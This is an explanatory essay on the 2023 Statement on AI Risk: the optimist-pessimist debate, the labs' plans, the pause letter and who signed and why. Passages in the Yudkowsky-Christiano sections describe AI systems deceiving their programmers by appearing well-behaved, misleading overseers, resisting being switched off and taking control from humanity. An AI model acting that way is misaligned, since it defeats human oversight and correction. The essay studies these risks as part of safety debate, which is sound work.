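# The 2023 Statement on AI Risk as Common Ground Between Optimists and Pessimists

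## What optimists and pessimists about AI safety disagreed on before 2023

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The sentence was unusual because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award (roughly, computer science's Nobel Prize), and with the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the third leading laboratory, also signed. So did executives from Microsoft and Google, though none from Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS's announcement on the internet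 forum LessWrong. Executives rarely sign a statement that ranks the risk from their own product with that of nuclear war. They were joined by signers who thought that building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) on the present course would almost certainly kill everyone.

Optimists and pessimists had agreed for years that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether anyone could prevent it, and how.

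### Stakes, tractability and strategy

Arguments about AI risk tend to mix up three questions. The first is about stakes, or how bad the worst outcome could be and whether it is likely enough to deserve serious effort. The second is about tractability, or how much available work, especially safety research, can reduce the risk in the time there is. The third is about strategy, or what people should do, such as build carefully, regulate, slow down or stop.

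Suppose two engineers inspect a cracked dam above a town. Both put the chance of collapse at 20 percent if nobody acts, and both would happily sign a sentence calling the dam the town's first priority. One of them thinks that pumping cement into the cracks will bring the chance down to 1 percent, so she wants to carry out repairs while the reservoir keeps filling. Her colleague has seen cement fail in this kind of rock. He thinks it will bring 20 percent down to 18, and he wants to drain the reservoir. Their two signatures give the town no help in choosing between them. (Nor would agreement about the cement end the argument, since one of them might think the owner will never consent to draining.)

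Optimists and pessimists about AI safety both think the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Optimists think that research, care and regulation can probably secure a good outcome, while pessimists think present methods will probably fail, so development must stop or wait a long time. Sceptics think extinction from AI is too unlikely or too remote to be a priority. "Optimist" is a relative term, since someone who sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe can count as an optimist about AI but would count as an alarmist about almost anything else. Many researchers fall somewhere between the optimists and the pessimists. They are unsure how hard the problem is and worry that people will mishandle it even if it is easy.

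Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. People in the field often summarise their view of it with a number, P(doom), an informal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People use different definitions and time spans, so two people's numbers may not measure the same thing.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, estimated the risk in an AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He put it at about 10 percent, and higher if advanced AI comes soon. He guessed that excellent preparation might cut the 10 percent to 5. Because few people worked on the problem, one more person could plausibly supply a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000, which he thought was a good deal. His calculation involves all three questions, since the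 10 percent concerns the stakes, the drop to 5 concerns tractability, and the decision to join the field concerns strategy. Christiano also accepted an interviewer's description of his figure as a change in expected value, meaning the share of the future's value that people stand to lose, which is not quite the same as the chance that everyone dies. He acknowledged that many people who care about AI risk would give a higher number.

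### From the 2015 letter to "Death with Dignity"

In 2015 people from all these camps could still sign the same open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported over 70 early signers. They included all three founders of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became the best-known home of the pessimist position. The Future of Life Institute's fuller list includes Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever (then at Google), Yann LeCun (then head of Facebook's AI laboratory), Nate Soares of MIRI, and Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley.

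They could all sign because the letter asked for so little. It recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explained the phrase by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty, and "potential pitfalls", but not extinction, and it asked no one to slow down. Sceptics could read it as a plea for good engineering, and pessimists as the first respectable support for work that MIRI had pursued for years. The signers agreed on a small part of strategy, more research, but the letter was vague about the stakes and did not address tractability.

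Seven years later Yudkowsky had concluded that the research would not succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death with Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. The title was an April Fools' joke, but his estimate of humanity's chances was serious. In his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarised Yudkowsky as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On this view, people should therefore maximise the log odds of survival by adopting the mindset of dying with dignity. Ladish doubted that they should adopt this mindset, which he found depressing and unlikely to help him do good work.

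The log odds explain how someone can expect to lose and still not give up. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If a research result doubles the odds, a world with a 1 percent chance of survival moves to about 2 percent, while a world with a 50 percent chance moves to about 67 percent. The first gain is much smaller in probability, but the two are equal in log odds. A person who believes the world is at 1 percent therefore still has a reason to do the work, without pretending that the chances are better. Christiano, who was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, recommended the same measure two months later.

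Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of more than forty points published on 5 June. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that did some world-changing piece of engineering and had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. This is much less than the mathematical proof of safety or perfect values that critics sometimes suppose pessimists demand. He also thought alignment was possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, since the methods that really work may turn out to be simple. But he argued that nobody has this textbook, and that finding its contents normally takes decades of failed attempts.

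Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements before its 27 disagreements. The two men held similar views on the stakes. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that left little opportunity to resist. He expected the world to become unrecognisable years, perhaps only months, after AI began to have a large impact. In 2019 he had put the odds of people rising to the occasion at 50-50, and the response to COVID had lowered his confidence.

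### Trial and error, or one critical try

The main technical dispute concerns what people can learn from weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers usually solve hard problems by building something, watching it fail and repairing it.
2. At some level of ability, an AI system could defeat the people who run it. If such a system is misaligned, it kills everyone, and nobody remains to do the repairing. Yudkowsky calls the first run at that level the "first critical try".
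3. Developers train a system by looking at its outputs and correcting the bad ones. They cannot correct an output that has already killed them, so they must do their corrective training on systems too weak to be dangerous.
4. The good behaviour from that training must then carry over to a much more capable system in circumstances it has never met. Yudkowsky expects that it won't.
5. Waiting does not remove the problem. Two years after the leading developer can build a system able to destroy the world, he estimates, five others will be able to as well.

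The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Yudkowsky argues that there is no reason for some problems to appear early, since a system has no real occasion to consider a takeover until it expects to succeed. A more capable system may also learn to deceive its programmers by appearing well-behaved, which would make the tests unreliable. Researchers can imitate such a situation with a weak model and train the bad behaviour away, but he expects the fix to be local and to fail once the system starts thinking in very different ways.

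He also offers human evolution as a precedent, treating it as the one observed case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. Natural selection shaped humans over a very long time to leave descendants. Then human intelligence increased sharply, technology developed in one fast burst, and people invented contraception. Human abilities carried over to the new environment, but the original "goal" of leaving descendants did not.

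Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused him of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejected. He pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards of interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a network) that they could not yet meet, so they had many problems they could safely try and fail to solve. He also expected developers to keep training as capability rose gradually, so that each system would differ only somewhat from the one before, with no leap from safe systems to dangerous ones.

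Christiano also argued that researchers can study in advance whether a model fakes good behaviour, and that if they solve this problem, they will be able to see the other problems it would have hidden. He thought evolution was a weak analogy because nobody was steering it, and that animal breeding was a closer one. If someone had deliberately bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour, though the traits might well break down at a level far beyond current human abilities. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off, but Christiano considered this slim evidence, because he thought MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

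Christiano has the stronger logical point, because a single irreversible test does not imply that practice is useless. But Yudkowsky did not quite claim that it does. In *AGI Ruin* he allows that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems. For rehearsal to help, he says, researchers would have to foresee every problem that will appear later, bring it about early, and find a solution that still works on the dangerous system, which he thinks "sounds possibly kinda hard". So they disagreed about how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, and in 2022 nobody had a way to measure that.

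The disagreement is also hard to settle by experiment. Both sides would learn something if a weak system misbehaved, but good behaviour encourages only the optimist, because the pessimist already expected it at this stage. Christiano found this frustrating and offered to bet, arguing that if twenty years of thought had given Yudkowsky real insight, he should be able to make better near-term predictions than other people. That is a fair demand, and the lack of such predictions is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less. It does little to show that the danger is absent, because we would expect the same lack of predictions if the problem appeared only at the critical level.

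Christiano's own position gave optimists limited comfort. He agreed no current plan for alignment was especially likely to work without a lot of iteration. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it. In his view, the need to get the critical try right made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but the scientific problem not much harder.

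Other researchers had similar thoughts but had kept them private. One commenter under Christiano's post had written a personal list of objections to *AGI Ruin* and found that it largely matched his. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private.

The two men also disagreed about strategy, though not along the lines that became familiar in 2023, since neither was then counting on a halt. Yudkowsky wrote that the big developers could not simply decide against building AGI, because chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. If they all held back, they would only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He gave Facebook AI Research, which LeCun had headed when he signed the 2015 letter, as an example of a large developer whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He thought the world needed a "pivotal act", a single step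 by an aligned AGI that would prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. His illustration was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he did not actually advocate this.

Christiano called the idea misguided. He argued that aligned systems could reduce the risk bit by bit, by advancing alignment research and by convincing people that the danger was real. He expected states to see a laboratory with the power to impose such an act as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was unlikely to succeed, but had better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall. He agreed, though, that "don't build powerful AI" was a hard policy to bring about. It would take a kind of coordination between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

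### The laboratories' position in early 2023

By early 2023, the companies had published their own views. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI was optimistic but took the stakes seriously. It acknowledged that some people in the field consider the risks fictitious, but said it would operate as if they were existential. It also said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable because the benefits could be so great.

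OpenAI's answer to the problem of the first critical try was to deploy less powerful versions and learn from them, which it hoped would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A gradual transition would also give governments time to regulate while the stakes were relatively low. The company planned to use AI to help people evaluate the output of more complex models, and later to help find new ideas for alignment. It was also open to independent audits, possible limits on the growth of computing power for new models, and coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures. In the more recent *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI still expects to need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment.

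Someone persuaded by *AGI Ruin* would find the plan's central idea, learning from users, beside the point. A company can learn a great deal from a million users about a chatbot that cannot defeat its makers, but it would still have no experience with the first system that can. The plan depends on AI improving gradually, as Christiano described.

The plan to enlist AI also raises the question of whether people can check work they could not have done themselves. Christiano thought they could, because verifying an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. Yudkowsky held that a system smarter than its overseers would find options they could not assess, and could choose its visible outputs to mislead them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, gives an example that favours Yudkowsky's view. It says that a novice chess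 player can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

Anthropic nonetheless favored an experimental approach, arguing that researchers make little progress without close contact with what they study, and that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. In its view, safety research therefore had to use the most capable models, so a safety-minded company had to build them. Anthropic admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, since such work could speed up the technology it feared. It reported that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public.

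On tractability, Anthropic declined to commit itself. It divided the possibilities into three scenarios and planned for each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to policy problems such as structural risks |
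| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, or dictate its values | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and sound the alarm so that institutions can prevent dangerous development |

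The labels can mislead, because hardly any of the optimists in this dispute thought that the existing techniques in the first row had already solved the problem. Those techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. The optimists' views mostly fit the middle row, where Anthropic also expected its own research to matter most. Yudkowsky's view is close to the bottom row but does not quite fit it, because he thinks the problem could be solved given a century and unlimited retries. Anthropic's "near-pessimistic" variant, in which the world would put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime, is closer to his view.

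By March 2023 Anthropic, a leading laboratory, had stated in writing the circumstances in which it would favour a halt, but those circumstances would be difficult to recognise. Anthropic noted that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Anthropic considered this compatible with training larger models, because the evidence would come from them. A pessimist would say that the same uncertainty is a reason not to train them. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter brought the choice between training and pausing to public attention.

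## March to May 2023: from the pause letter to a single sentence

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), known as the pause letter, appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Several people who took the risk of extinction seriously refused to sign. Altman thought the letter made the wrong demand, and Yudkowsky thought its demand was too weak. Two months later, both signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that made no specific demand.

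### What the pause letter asked for

To argue for a pause, the letter quotes OpenAI's own *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that independent review and limits on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point". The letter then says, "That point is now."

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to work with governments on seven measures: new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The letter did not call for a halt to AI research in general.

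Two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute answered objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One objection was that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute suggested setting a threshold for the total computation used in a training run. It conceded that the governance measures would take much longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will for them.

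The letter also raised several worries at once. It asked whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two of these worries are close to the stakes optimists and pessimists had been arguing about.

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first names in Fortune on the morning of 29 March. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both had advised the institute's staff on the text, which most other signers first saw when the institute asked them to sign. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the signers. The total is uncertain, since the letter's own page shows 31,810 signatures and a study from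 that May gives more than 50,000. The institute had trouble with false names because the text leaked before its release and people maliciously added other people's names to the list.

No pause followed. In September, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He described their executives as locked in a "race to the bottom".

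### Refusals from both sides

Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and lead author of the first paper in the letter's footnotes, called it "dripping with #AIHype", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Her refusal to sign is easy to explain, but it is harder to explain why the laboratory heads didn't sign, because they had said in public that the danger was serious.

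Altman responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. He agreed with parts of it but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He objected to the letter's strategy and facts, but did not dismiss the danger or rule out ever pausing. OpenAI had already said that developers might need to slow down at critical junctures.

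The proposed rule would also have restricted OpenAI the most, since rivals with weaker models could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. The institute thought six months was too short for others to catch up.

Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the letter either, and they seem to have given no public reasons at the time. Anthropic had argued earlier that month that safety research needs the most capable models, which may be why Amodei did not sign, though this is a guess. Bill Gates, who later signed the statement, declined to sign the letter because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem.

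The Future of Life Institute's own explanation was that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other. A laboratory that stops alone gives up its lead, and the world is hardly safer if its rivals carry on. A public commitment by all the laboratories would remove that pressure, but each would have to trust the others to keep it. If this explanation is right, a laboratory head's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

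Yudkowsky refused for the opposite reason, which he explained in TIME on 29 March in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He respected the people who had signed and believed a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and was "asking for too little to solve it". He also objected to its emphasis on "human-competitive" intelligence, because he was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

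His objection follows from his argument about the first critical try. If researchers need decades to learn how to align a superintelligence, a laboratory that resumes after six months faces nearly the same odds as before. He therefore wanted an indefinite halt to large training runs. He thought allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the danger from such runs. In *AGI Ruin*, less than a year earlier, he had written that the big developers could not just decide not to build AGI. Now he wanted governments to stop them, though he wrote that he would consider such a change of policy a miracle.

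His article suggests why he would not sign a letter he considered an improvement. He thought people hearing about the problem for the first time deserved an honest account of what solving it would take. He also thought policymakers would agree to such a large demand only if they realised that carrying on as usual would kill their own children. On that view, a modest demand could do harm by making the danger seem small.

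The institute could not have won both men over by changing the length of the pause. A longer one would have come closer to what Yudkowsky wanted but given Altman more to object to.

### Why the early signers signed

*Why They're Worried* (2023) examined whether the people who signed the pause letter agreed with it. Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who wrote it, sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through personal conversations and the rest as answers to written questions. The study was a course paper without peer review, and the students admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Those with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to respond.

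Almost none of the signers who answered had much hope that the laboratories would pause, and some doubted a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of those who signed without endorsing the whole text, but they report that few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read all of the letter.

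They signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to notice how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody understood. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many of their own worries had little to do with extinction. They mentioned misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, weapons, people growing attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Vardi told the interviewers that "Doomsday is not upon us". James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was extinction, and he argued that even a 1 percent chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

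The signers agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, and none of them would leave AI entirely to the free market. Surprisingly, though, some signers did not accept that the stakes were so high, while Altman and Yudkowsky, who did, had not signed.

Part of the reason is probably that some people had more to lose by signing than others. A professor gave up nothing if the letter succeeded, so he could weigh up the text and sign if he agreed with it on average, as Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, described. Altman could not easily do the same, because the letter's main demand was that companies like his stop training their next model. Yudkowsky could have signed without losing much, but he cared about what his name would appear to endorse.

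### The idea of a single sentence

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, David Krueger, then a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed writing one sentence instead of a longer letter, to draw broader consensus.

Krueger had long wanted a public discussion. He later told a committee of the Canadian parliament that he had gone to study under Bengio in Montreal already worried about extinction, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be. He found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. He said that the subject was a "taboo topic" for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) described how, in the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked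 whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took up the idea. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the thinking in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the particular risks or how to prevent them. He said CAIS had avoided a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because such a list "dilutes the message". The pause letter had offered roughly this kind of menu, with a moratorium, protocols and seven governance measures.

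The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first sought signatures from a few well-known experts, among them Hinton, who had left Google in May to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The statement then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. More than 350 people had signed by the time the statement came out on 30 May. American and European officials met in Sweden that day, with AI regulation on the agenda.

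A short preamble explained the statement's purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, CAIS wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took these risks seriously.

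A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. Suppose half the researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, but each believes the others would think him a crank. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence as confirmation. They would learn from an anonymous survey that half the department is worried, but not whom they could safely talk to. If they had a public list of names, each would know who else is worried and that the others had seen the same list. Hendrycks had this sort of silence in mind when he told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He thought it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers".

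For that purpose, the signatories' names mattered more than the details of the text. Within days of the statement, reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, and she replied that "we must first mitigate its risks" in order to seize the opportunities of AI. Unlike in the spring, she did not laugh, but the question was also milder.

### Why fewer claims win more signers

Every claim in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that CAIS invites 1,000 people, and that each signs only if he accepts everything in the text. Of these, 90 percent accept a claim about the stakes, and 40 percent accept a six-month pause. The sentence about stakes alone gets 900 signatures. A text that contains both claims cannot get more than 400, because only 400 people accept the pause. It cannot get fewer than 300 either, since only 100 people reject the claim about stakes, and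 at worst all 100 of them are among the 400. If *p* is the share of people who accept both claims, then

0.9 + 0.4 − 1 ≤ *p* ≤ 0.4,

or between 30 and 40 percent.

A list of popular claims can be less popular than any one of them. Suppose that 90 percent of people accept each of seven measures, and that people's views on each are independent. Then only 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, accept all seven. In practice, people who like one kind of regulation tend to like the others, so the true share would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 90 percent.

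The argument concerns the share of invited people who sign and the range of their opinions, not the total number of signatures. The pause letter received tens of thousands more signatures than the statement because anyone could sign it, while CAIS published only names it had checked and considered notable enough.

Real signers are also less strict than the imaginary ones. Vardi, for example, signed the pause letter although he mostly disagreed with it. Yudkowsky refused to sign it, even though he considered its central request better than nothing. The arithmetic does not explain his refusal, because he objected to what the letter left out, and a shorter text leaves out even more. Yet he did sign the later statement, as Worley (2023) noted in *Statement on AI Risk*, a blog post that welcomed the new text as short and narrow. This is probably because people read a specific demand as a judgement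 of what would be enough. The statement makes no specific demand, so signing it does not suggest that a six-month pause, or any other measure, would be enough.

Leaving out a pause also dealt with Altman's complaint that the earlier letter lacked nuance about where to pause, since a statement that proposes no pause doesn't need that nuance. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) correctly pointed out that the statement's 22 words hardly contain more nuance than the letter he had criticised.

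But agreement on a shorter text shows less about what the signers believe. In the illustration, 40 percent of the people invited want a pause. Among the 900 who sign the sentence about stakes, between 300 and 400 want one, or 33 to 44 percent. Knowing that someone signed therefore hardly helps in predicting whether they want a pause. A signature under both claims would show that they do, provided they meant every word, which the early signers of the pause letter often did not.

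## 30 May 2023: who signed, and what reasons they gave

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out. By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's website showed about 690 names, with a button to load more. The site groups signatories as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and readers can learn little from these groups about what signatories think can be done about the risk. For example, Altman and Yudkowsky are both in the second group.

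About 100 of the 690 signers worked at one of the three laboratories whose heads signed: more than 60 at Google DeepMind, nearly 30 at OpenAI and about 15 at Anthropic. Academics made up a much larger share. Soon after the release, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, counted over 250 university professors, as Mowshowitz (2023) reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #14*. The other signers included a former president of Estonia, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, climate scientists and philosophers. They came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

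Most of the signers are not known for any opinion on whether alignment is solvable, so the full list can't be divided into optimists and pessimists. Those who had spoken about it publicly disagreed widely, even when they worked in the same building.

### The laboratory heads and their alignment researchers

Altman had given his reasons to a Senate subcommittee earlier in May. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, adding that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent this. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research on language models, and an international safety organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Roose reported that Altman also supported licences for companies that build the largest models. None of these proposals required OpenAI to stop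 training new models.

Hassabis and Amodei had joined Altman that month at a meeting with President Biden and Vice President Harris about regulating AI. Six co-founders of Amodei's company signed the statement. All three men ran companies competing to build the technology, so they presumably thought somebody could build it safely, or at least that their own companies would do it more safely than others. This makes them optimists in the sense used here, although Amodei later told Axios that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

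Alignment researchers at these companies also signed. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving led alignment teams at Google DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez did similar research at Anthropic. They were not necessarily all optimists. Few people would take such a job if they thought the research was useless, but a researcher can think the work is worth doing and still expect it to fail, as the discussion of log odds showed. In July 2023 Fast Company gave Leike's P(doom) as 10 to 90 percent, a range too wide to class him as an optimist or a pessimist.

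Leike had also publicly disagreed with the industry's direction. In the spring he warned against "scrambling to integrate LLMs everywhere" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Within days, OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases online. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety cited this as an example of a company failing to act on its own interest in safety. Leike and Altman both worked at OpenAI and signed the statement, but they disagreed about how carefully the company should move.

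### The academics

Hinton's main reason was timing. He used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or further, but by May 2023 he no longer did. This is a reason to start work at once, but it doesn't settle whether the work will succeed. Bengio was equally uncertain, and told the BBC around the time of the statement that he felt lost, as Mowshowitz noted. Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter.

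Some of the academics who signed had shown little fear of extinction. Moshe Vardi, who had said that spring that doomsday was not imminent, signed the statement, as did Benjamin Rosman, another early signer of the pause letter. The security expert Bruce Schneier later explained that he had not been thinking of the word "extinction" when he signed. Vardi's positions are compatible, since someone can think a disaster is far off and still want governments to prepare for it, but this makes a professor's signature weak evidence of alarm.

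Hendrycks, who organised the statement, gave this kind of precautionary reason in the Center for AI Safety's press release. He said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb. He added that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also argued that the world had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. These are good arguments for preparing early, and a person could accept all of them without having a view on how hard alignment is.

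Academics could also use the list to find collaborators. One researcher complained in the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction* that CAIS was slow to publish new signatures. He wrote that it was nice that Hinton had signed, but most people would never collaborate with Hinton and needed to know who had signed at their own university. Another signer, writing later in the same thread, called it the most important statement on AI risk to date. This signer's slides for talks to charities, business leaders or government officials almost always included the full sentence and a selection of the names.

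### Yudkowsky, Soares and the advocates of a halt

The Center for AI Safety's list identifies Yudkowsky as senior research fellow and co-founder of MIRI. The next name is Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director. They are the only two people on the list who gave MIRI as their employer. Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length the year before, appears a few lines above them.

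CAIS did not advertise Yudkowsky's support. Its press release named the laboratory heads, people who had written standard textbooks and three Turing Award winners, but nobody from MIRI. In January 2026 the fifty names at the top of its website did not include him either. This was probably sensible, because the statement was meant to show that concern about extinction had spread well beyond the people who were famous for it, and Yudkowsky was the most famous of them.

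Yudkowsky and Soares have not tried to distance themselves from the statement. The publisher's description of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) begins with the 2023 letter and the claim that the AI race has only intensified since, then introduces them as "two signatories of that letter".

The statement is milder than what the pessimists believe. For somebody who thinks that everyone on Earth will almost certainly die, calling the problem "a global priority" is an understatement, but he can sign it without saying anything false. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* raised objections that a pessimist might share. He called the statement "a step, likely one that couldn't be skipped", but complained that it stopped just short of acknowledging a real probability of extinction. He also thought the comparison with nuclear war was wrong, because nuclear war would leave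 survivors who could do better next time.

Three of the other pessimists came from Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London: Connor Leahy, its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, its head of strategy, and Chris Scammell, its chief operating officer. Leahy was pessimistic because people understand so little about the AI systems they are building. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes a 2023 remark to TIME in which he called these systems "alien" and asked why anyone would expect "some huge pile of math", trained on the whole internet, to be normal or understandable. His argument is mostly about tractability, since engineers can't easily correct a system's goals if they can't tell what those goals are.

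Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is listed just below Soares and is more pessimistic than anyone else mentioned here. The Future of Life Institute's leaders also signed, including Max Tegmark and the executive director, Anthony Aguirre. But the well-known advocates of a halt account for only a handful of the 690 names.

### What the signers' estimates mean

Many signers have estimated the probability of an AI disaster, before or after signing, but they don't all mean the same event. Some estimates are for human extinction, and others are for existential catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie define as any event from which humanity could never recover its full potential. This would include a permanent dictatorship run with the help of AI, even if nobody died when it took power.

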